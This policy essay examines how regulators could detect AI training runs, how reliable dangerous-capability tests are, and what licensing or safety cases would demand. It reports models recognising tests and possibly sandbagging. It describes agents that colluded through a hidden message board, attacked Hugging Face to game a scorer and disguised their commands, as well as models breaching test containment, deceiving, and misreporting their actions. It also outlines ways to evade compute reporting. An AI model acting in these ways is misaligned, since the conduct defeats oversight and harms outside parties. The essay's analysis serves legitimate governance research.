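A regulator could look for undeclared training runs by metering the power entering a building, which is much easier than installing a probe on every chip. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls rhythmically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute observation, or about three false alarms per site per day. The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but combining observations over a full day still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

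In small experiments, disguising a training run also increased the compute needed to train a model to the same standard by 93% to 267%, which might deter a company even if detection is imperfect. However, the power data were simulated, and the detector works by picking up a regular cycle in power use, so other machinery with a similar cycle would set it off.

All these sensors need access to a site the regulator already knows about. Analysts can use satellite images to find unknown sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that this works for unconcealed sites down to about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt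 figure comes from a single open study, whose classifier found every site above that size and missed every one below it in a small sample.

Thermal images can add evidence that a site is in use, because a data centre's temperature stays fairly steady all day. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Electricity companies' records have the same weakness. A constant 10-megawatt load could come from AI or from one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified.

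A site too small to stand out in satellite images could train a model with systemic risk under the EU AI Act. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips reach the Act's compute threshold in 29 days, and 1,000 chips reach it in about nine and a half months. A run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size of today's largest, would take 320,000 such chips for 90 days, and a building or campus that holds them is hard to overlook. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, however. Supply records put a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips, since perhaps a million of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips have no traceable owner.

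These are my ratings, which follow Ansari's where the newer studies give no reason to change them.

| Method | Cooperative party | Hostile party |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Currently deployable | Currently deployable for a customer, but no independent check on a company that owns its chips |
| Identity checks | Near-term | Near-term, with investigation of owners |
| Workload classification | Currently deployable | Near-term, if the regulator controls the sensors |
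| Power metering at a known site | Currently deployable for total use, near-term for recognising training | Requires R&D |
| Satellite and thermal imaging | Currently deployable above 10 megawatts | Requires R&D for concealed sites |

A reporting law would benefit from every method in the table but can work without them, although the regulator would then depend on whistleblowers to expose dishonest companies. A ban on large runs can work only if some combination of these methods, or inspection in their place, is effective against a hostile party.

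### When the run is in several places

The ratings assume that one provider or site hosts the whole run. If each cloud provider had to report any customer who used more than 10^25 FLOP, a developer could avoid being reported by splitting the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run from the previous section equally among four providers. Each would supply only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so none would report the customer, even though all their records were accurate. Banks have a similar problem with customers who split a large payment to stay below a reporting limit.

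Somebody has to add up each customer's computing use across providers, which is why identity checks are important. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to issue warnings when a customer reaches set fractions of the threshold. Heim and colleagues propose that providers also track how fast a customer is computing, since a high rate can reveal a large project before any one provider's total does. These measures need no new science, but they do need a law that lets competing providers send their records to a common authority, and agreements between governments when the providers are in different countries.

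Until recently, slow connections made it impractical to spread one training run over distant sites. Normally, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the data, and combines its adjustments with those of the other groups after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years. Low-communication training reduces the traffic. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy for up to 500 steps before sharing the accumulated change, instead of sharing after every step. Developers can also shrink each message by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes. The results are slightly worse. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates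 that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training (2025)* distinguishes large companies that link several of their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. The largest community run known in 2026 is Covenant 72B, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion training tokens. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), a newsletter on AI research, it used about 20 participants with eight B200 chips each. By the 6ND formula, its training compute was

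6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is about a twentieth of the European threshold and one two-thousandth of a 10^27 run.

The gap between decentralised and frontier training runs may narrow. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for frontier runs, but doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips to catch up this decade. A fixed legal threshold is much easier to reach than the frontier, though. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once reached a speed that would produce 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the European threshold. Such a project would probably recruit in public, so a regulator could find it easily but would have more difficulty deciding which participant has a developer's duties.

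### Is AI compute too ordinary to govern?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) that what people call AI is a global system of computing devices, networks, data and software, not a distinct thing to govern. In *It's just distributed computing*, Mueller adds that machine learning was part of this system long before the current alarm. If so, a regulator who wants to control AI training has to control computing in general. In a 2025 conference abstract, Mueller concludes that many proposals are either infeasible or require "extraordinary centralizations of power".

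The main reply to Mueller's objection is that frontier training is concentrated in very large data centres. Epoch AI puts one of the largest, Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Companies that can afford such sites have little reason to train over the public internet, where they would get less from each chip. Their plans to link several sites involve gigawatt-scale data centres, and connecting these does not make them easier to hide. So the objection fails for rules that cover only the largest runs.

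It is stronger for a threshold of 10^25, which a few thousand chips can reach, and algorithmic progress will keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* notes that synthetic data generation and the attempts that models write during reinforcement learning are easier to spread out than pre-training, and both take a growing share of compute. Mueller's worry about power also grows as the threshold falls, because checking the few customers who rent tens of thousands of chips intrudes on hardly anyone, but looking for a run divided among many small sites would mean collecting records on many people doing ordinary computing.

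## Can capability tests support a decision to release or block a model?

Regulators can use training compute to decide which models to examine more closely. That examination is usually a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. Companies and governments already attach consequences to the results.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines High and Critical levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. A test score alone doesn't trigger these measures. An internal group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether to deploy, and the company's leaders can reject its advice. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical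 capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The same day, Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts. OpenAI was responding both to the test result and to a serious security incident during testing.

Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of models with systemic risk should evaluate them and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI (2026) has published a second framework that matches its practices to this code and to California's law. But the developer runs most of the tests. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter whose signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to verify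 evaluation results and, if necessary, remove models from the market. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models and provide a second opinion, but the institute does not license models.

Under these policies, a test that finds dangerous capabilities can justify blocking a model or adding safeguards. A test that finds none can justify releasing the model, but this use needs much stronger evidence.

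### How testers build a dangerous-capability test

Testers start with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and what stops them today. In one threat model, a person with no laboratory training wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence but would currently get stuck on the practical work. Testers then choose tasks that stand in for the obstacle. They can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they use written questions about virology or laboratory exercises with safer materials. For hacking, a common task is "capture the flag", in which the model has to break into another machine and retrieve hidden information.

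The next step is elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's full ability. Testers decide which version of the model to use, whether to switch off its refusals, what tools to provide, and how many attempts to allow. They score the attempts against a fixed criterion and compare the score with a threshold that determines what happens next.

Each step of a capability test involves a judgement that the final score doesn't show. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for testers to report the model version, the environment, the elicitation procedure, and the assumptions that connect the score to a risk. It also lists setting practical thresholds for unacceptable capability among the unsolved research problems.

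### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 100 times and always fails. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

If a model fails a task in all 100 attempts, the tester can say that its success rate is probably below 3%, but not that it is zero. A model with a 1% success rate would fail all 100 attempts 37% of the time, yet someone who made 500 attempts would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success. This matters more for hacking, where attempts can be cheap and the attacker can see which one worked, than for laboratory work, where each attempt takes days or weeks. To show that the success rate is probably below 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 failures in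 a row.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the tasks resemble what an attacker would do. Above all, the 3% applies only to the elicitation methods the testers used. If better tools would raise the success rate to 30%, running another 3,000 trials without those tools would not reveal it. Casper and Mindermann similarly argue that the worst behaviour found in any safety test is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and they conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

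### When testers don't try hard enough

Weak elicitation is probably the most common reason a test misses a capability. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult computer-based problems to biology novices, some of whom had access to AI models while others had only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with the models' help. Looking only at the novices' results would therefore have led to an underestimate of what the models could contribute.

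Testers can draw out more of a model's capabilities in several ways. They can test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests, because refusals don't reliably show what a determined user can get from a model. Casper and Mindermann cite a competition that found over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI products. Testers can also give the model better tools, or make small changes to its weights and test it again. For an open-weight model, a fair test should include deliberate retraining, since any user can do that after release.

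Even a diligent company has less time to test a model before release than outsiders have afterward. METR (2026) notes that outsiders may take months to develop tools that make a released model more useful, while companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. A company also has a commercial reason to stop looking once its tests find nothing dangerous. So a rule that requires a test but doesn't specify how to elicit the model's capabilities rewards the developer who tests least thoroughly.

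### Models that recognise a test

Elicitation relies on the assumption that more effort brings out more ability. This assumption may fail if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness, the ability to tell tests from real use, in 12 models. The researchers showed each model 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether the user seemed to genuinely need the answer. Each record's score was the proportion of answers that pointed to a test.

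The team's main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three closed-weight families the newest model had the highest.

| Models | AUROC, from older to newer |
|---|---|
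| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four open-weight models | Between 0.78 and 0.81 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but Anthropic has since followed it with more capable models, so the top score may well be higher now.

Every model tended to judge records written by Claude as real use, whatever the record was about. Which model wrote a record explained 11% of the variation in scores for real-use records, so some of the apparent awareness may be sensitivity to writing style. Questions that worked well on one model could understate another's awareness by up to 0.08, which is more than the gap between some of the models in the table.

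Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on spontaneous awareness of being tested, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This depends on the model answering honestly, which nobody has verified. A model that tends to hide its abilities could also hide its ability to recognise tests.

Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves, and there is some evidence that it does. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed the internal signals associated with awareness of being tested, and the model's safety-related behaviour also changed. According to Casper and Mindermann, the testing group Apollo Research saw so much explicit reasoning about being tested in Claude 4.6 that it decided its tests could not give reliable evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as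 its developers intend.

That finding concerns what a model chooses to do. In a test of what a model *can* do, awareness of being tested is a problem only if the model then underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. No current method can show that a model did its best. Changing its weights slightly and testing it again may expose a hidden ability, but most outsiders don't have access to the weights of closed models.

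### From a score to real harm

Even an accurate test score may be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether that ability would help a novice who had to do the lab work by hand.

An uplift study tries to test directly whether a model helps people by comparing those who have access to it with those who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such study in a physical biology laboratory, which took place in the summer of 2025. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work,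 without instruction, on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, and the models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. An analysis designed after the trial combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely,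 with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

AI may still have made a difference, because the trial had little power to detect one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the real rates were much lower. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have missed the effect nearly two times in three. The estimate of 1.4 is consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial benefit, though a fivefold increase is unlikely for the models and users tested.

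The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues used many of the same models and got a very different result.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Work | Five tasks in a laboratory | Eight sets of problems on a computer |
| Time | Eight weeks | Up to 13 hours per task |
| Estimated effect of AI | Success 1.4 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62) | Answers 4.2 times as accurate (2.6 to 6.9) |

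The two effects are measures of different things, but the direction of the gap makes sense. A model can answer a written question, but a participant in the laboratory also has to notice when the model is wrong and carry out its advice. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

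The laboratory result could still understate the risk. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped with troubleshooting. A more practised user might also have got more from the models. But participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. The study also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

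Regulators also need to estimate how much harm a given uplift would cause. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift, if a future version of the trial found one, with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A regulator who wants to limit the risk of an outbreak therefore cannot copy a number from an uplift study into a threshold, and has only expert judgement to convert uplift into risk.

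### Tests that models have outgrown

For several years, companies could argue that a model that did worse than experts on a biology benchmark probably couldn't give a novice expert-level help. That argument no longer works for most of these benchmarks, because METR reports that models now do better than experts on them. A high score doesn't show whether a model could help with a weapon or is only good at answering questions. Several developers have said that their tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, and some have said the same about hacking.

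Harder benchmarks help for a while, but new ones often become too easy for models within months. Laboratory trials should stay useful longer because they measure an effect on people, and they cost less than one might expect. METR puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark and an estimated $0.4 million for another. Time is a larger problem than cost, since the trial took a team of four more than a year and companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

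METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check the faster benchmarks, which developers would still run on every model. This seems workable for testing how much a model helps novices. Testing how much it helps a team of experts design something new would be much harder, since there are fewer experts to recruit and it's less clear what counts as success.

### Keeping the test from causing the harm

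A policy that requires dangerous-capability tests also depends on testers being able to run them safely. A good test of hacking ability gives a capable model the right tools, plenty of time, and an instruction to break into something, usually with its normal safeguards switched off. Two sets of incidents in 2026 showed that the test environment could fail.

In July, OpenAI ran a hacking benchmark on agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could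 fool it.

The incident harmed an outside company and also undermined the test as evidence. In about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of the commands they ran. The disguises were small in scale, but a regulator who receives a score and a log would need to know that both are genuine. The investigation was also limited, because the three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, had to rely heavily on AI to read the records, and lacked data on some of the relevant activity.

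In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found three of the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and later found the fourth in runs that its initial search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no other cases as severe.

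Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but some tests need a live internet connection and so cannot be fully isolated. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt security controls alone will be enough.

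The incidents also complicate the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model that recognises a test will behave better than it would in real use. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Anthropic at first took these statements as evidence of what the model believed. It later concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards the idea that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company had relied too much on what the model wrote.

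When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to say what they would do on the real internet. A more realistic test would give better evidence, but it often requires connecting the model to more systems that it could damage. Testers have no general way to make a test both realistic and contained.

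### How mature are the assumptions?

In the ratings below, a hostile party can be the developer or the model. A developer can test carelessly or hide a result, and a model can underperform or interfere with the test even when its developer is honest.

| Assumption | How much depends on it | Cooperative party | Hostile party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests can reveal a dangerous ability | Necessary for any capability trigger | Currently deployable | Near-term against a developer, if a government tests the model itself; requires R&D against a model that underperforms |
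| Tests can rule out a dangerous ability | Necessary if a clean result permits release | Requires R&D | Requires R&D |
| Testers can detect deliberate underperformance | Necessary if a clean result permits release | Requires R&D | Requires R&D |
| Scores predict real-world harm | Helpful, since a regulator can set thresholds cautiously | Near-term for help to novices, requires R&D for help to experts | The same, if a government has access to the model |
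| New tests arrive before models outgrow the old ones | Replaceable by uplift studies where there is time | Near-term | Near-term, if the tests stay secret |
| The test environment contains the model | Necessary for realistic tests of hacking and autonomous action | Near-term | Requires R&D if the model looks for a way out |

The government tests in the first row depend on secure access to the model. Casper and Mindermann say such access is technically possible and could even be double-blind, so that the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never learns which tests the evaluator ran. Someone still has to do the engineering and decide how much access each test requires.

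### Deciding with imperfect tests

A test can be useful without being conclusive, but weak testing damages the case for release much more than the case for caution. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. The test detects the ability 70% of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it isn't. A positive result raises the chance to 78%, and a negative one lowers it to about 7%. If the model sandbags or the testers do a poor job, so that detection drops to 30%, a positive result still raises the chance to 60%, but a negative one only lowers it to about 16%.

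Most experts and forecasters had expected the laboratory trial to show a larger effect, and METR says that several lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the result. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its respondents' forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The trial also measured how well novices do without AI. People had disagreed about this, and future trials can use the measurement as a baseline.

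The main objection is that an official test may give false reassurance. Anthropic tested its models extensively before release, but those tests did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests for the behaviour involved, but expects that other gaps remain. A company under commercial pressure can also treat a failure to find problems as proof that there are none.

How serious this objection is depends on the default rule. If a developer may release a model unless a test finds a danger, every missed dangerous ability leads to a release without extra protection. If safeguards apply to all frontier models unless strong evidence shows that one doesn't need them, the same missed ability does less damage. Ruling out danger is then helpful but not necessary, because it only determines when a developer can relax the safeguards. Requiring safeguards by default means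 that some harmless models will carry restrictions that frustrate legitimate scientists. This approach also depends on safeguards that work. These take months to build, so METR recommends developing them before a trial shows an urgent need.

The decision also has to be reversible. If a trial six months after release shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, a company that controls the weights can tighten its safeguards or withdraw access. METR thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in that case if misuse is unlikely. A developer who publishes the weights cannot do either, so the same reassuring test result gives much weaker support for an open release.

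## What would a licensing authority need to know before it approved a model?

A licence depends on ruling out danger, but capability tests are better at finding it. Most current AI law lets a developer release a model unless someone has grounds to object. Under licensing, the developer would have to wait until an authority agreed that the model was safe enough, so inconclusive evidence would mean refusal. Belfield proposes such a scheme, in which only supervised developers could train risky frontier systems. The EU and the US states with frontier laws have not adopted licensing, but some of their powers come close to it.

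### Powers that stop short of a licence

The most prominent recent proposal is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive opposes a general pause but sets out five principles for legislation. Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as loss of control and help with biological weapons. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. The strongest provision would let the government block both releases and internal training that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

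The plan would also make developers wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. According to Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself.

Parekh calls the combination close to a "license to train". That fairly describes the scope of the power, but the burden of proof would differ. An agency would need evidence of unacceptable risk to block a model, whereas an applicant for a licence must provide evidence of safety. Another of Amodei's principles is closer to licensing, because an agency would block any model that crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

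An earlier Anthropic draft for Congress, which Politico obtained, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). An agency applying that rule would also have to decide how likely the harm must be, since almost any capable model has a tiny chance of contributing to a disaster.

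In the EU, a company that knows it is building one of the most advanced models has to tell the European Commission but does not need approval. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request access to a model for evaluation, require safeguards, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, officials can request measures against a systemic risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", and can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". They prefer to begin with technical discussions, and can make a company's promises binding. The Commission can therefore act before a disaster, but it has to find the problem itself.

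Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditors have a narrower job than a licensing authority would. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* says they check whether a company follows its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps, so a company could pass by following a framework that is too weak.

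### What "safe enough" adds to a test result

Before approving a model, a licensing authority would need an argument that releasing it to particular users, with particular safeguards, keeps the risk below a level society accepts. Test results alone can't establish this, because they describe only what the model did under certain conditions. Safety engineers call such an argument a safety case. It states a claim about a system in a given setting, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

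Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a hypothetical developer could argue that its assistant adds little risk of misuse. The developer measures how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, feeds that into a model of how attackers would respond, and keeps updating the estimate after release. Here is a much simplified version with invented numbers:

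extra attacks per year = A × e × p × (r − 1)

A is the number of people a year who would try to use the assistant for a biological attack, and e is the share who get past its safeguards. An attacker without the assistant succeeds with probability p, and unrestricted help from the assistant multiplies that probability by r.

1. **State the claim.** The developer claims that the assistant, running on its own servers, will cause fewer than 0.01 extra successful attacks a year, or one per century. The limit is a political choice that no experiment can settle.
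2. **Describe the threat.** From intelligence reports and past cases, the developer estimates that 200 people a year would try, so A = 200.
3. **Attack the safeguards.** Hired experts need several weeks to get dangerous help, and the developer keeps closing their accounts. It concludes that only 5% of attackers would persist and succeed in evading the safeguards, so e = 0.05 and ten people get through.
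4. **Estimate the uplift.** The developer takes p to be 0.1% and r to be 1.4. The result is 10 × 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.004 extra attacks a year, which is below the limit.
5. **Keep watching.** Suppose someone later publishes an easy way around the safeguards and e rises to 50%. The estimate becomes 0.04, and the developer has to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model.

The evidence for step 4 is inadequate. The ratio of 1.4 is an estimate from the laboratory trial in the previous section, and its 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62. Using 2.62 instead gives 0.016 attacks a year, so the trial is compatible with both granting and refusing the licence. The trial measured success at ordinary laboratory tasks, and nobody knows whether the same ratio applies to a real attack.

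The other inputs are nearly as uncertain. Red-teamers, who attack the safeguards to test them, can measure how many hours they needed, but not how many criminals would have given up. Successful biological attacks are too rare to give a reliable value for p. If A and p could each be ten times higher or lower, the estimate runs from 0.00004 to 0.4 attacks a year. The calculation is still useful for comparing safeguards and for noticing when a new method of evasion has greatly increased the risk, but it can't support a licence that depends on a precise limit.

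Developers of the strongest models can't avoid the calculation by arguing that their models are too weak to help. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A safety case for such a model has to rest on its safeguards and on how the model behaves.

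### What aircraft and reactors have that models lack

Aviation authorities ask for numbers too. For large passenger aircraft, US and European guidance sets a target of no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for each type of failure. Nobody flies a prototype for a billion hours to check. Engineers know how parts fail, through metal fatigue or corrosion for example, and have measured how often, so they can calculate the rate for the whole system. If two independent hydraulic systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is

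10^−5 × 10^−5 = 10^−10.

Reactor engineers combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies in the same way.

The same multiplication can badly underestimate the risk for AI. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests. If their mistakes were independent, only 0.01% of those requests would get past both. But an attacker searches for wording that fools them, and wording that fools one filter may well fool a similar one, so the true figure could be close to 1%, a hundred times higher. Developers also don't have an agreed list of the ways a large model can fail, let alone a rate for each.

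Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have made the comparison worse by borrowing only part of the method. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Most safety cases for AI start once the model exists and argue that testers found nothing wrong. A fuller case would cover decisions about training methods, model design and company management, and continue until the model is retired.

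An authority could require this sort of record now. Doing so would probably catch careless decisions earlier, but it would not supply the missing failure rates. The record could also become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They discuss a criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence because building a case for safety makes people reason worse. An authority could reduce that problem by asking a separate team to argue against approval.

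### How far could the authority trust the file?

A licensing authority can't rely on even a good argument if the company has hidden a failed test. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose four assurance levels are mentioned in the first section, gives the most detailed account of what outsiders would need to see.

| Level | What auditors can examine | A conclusion they could support | Rough cost | Readiness in January 2026 |
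|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | The model through its programming interface, with safety filters on or off, plus company statements | Three weeks of tests found no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable |
| 2, moderate | The model without safeguards, samples of training logs, records of decisions, and staff | The company's test results are reproducible and it followed its release procedure | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
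| 3, high | The internals of all models, training data, and continuous records of computing | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| 4, very high | All of this plus the physical hardware, at short notice | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

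The upper two levels were not achievable in January 2026, for both technical and organisational reasons. At the third level, auditors have to account for a company's computing well enough to rule out a large secret run, which Brundage and colleagues describe as technically challenging. They also need cryptographic records of how the company trained its models and software that continuously checks those models for changes. The fourth level adds chips that can prove what they ran and logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. It also requires several audit teams that are independent of one another, and probably government involvement.

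Illinois will probably get audits at the first or second level. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives auditors about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. That should be enough time to learn to check whether a company followed its procedures, but not to catch one that lies well.

Time also constrains Amodei's plan. A first-level audit takes from a few weeks to a few months, so many would fit within a 60- to 90-day wait. But the laboratory work in the trial behind the worked example's 1.4 took eight weeks, nearly all of a 60-day wait, and researchers would also need time to design the trial, recruit participants and analyse the results. The evidence that the safety case most needs would therefore probably arrive too late unless preparation began well before the model was ready.

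Better auditing doesn't solve the scientific problem either. The audit levels that Brundage and colleagues describe measure how confident an outsider can be in a company's claims about its systems and practices. Even at the third level, they list unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques as a remaining uncertainty. An honest company could therefore pass a very demanding audit and still release a model whose dangers nobody yet knows how to recognise.

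### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A release gate can work without answers to all of these questions. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, and describes what the company considered high levels of deception. The model also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

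OpenAI based its decision on a simple comparison between the new model and its predecessor, which was already in use. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said that the new model did worse on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its own actions. The new model failed to meet OpenAI's standard, so OpenAI didn't have to estimate how many people it might harm.

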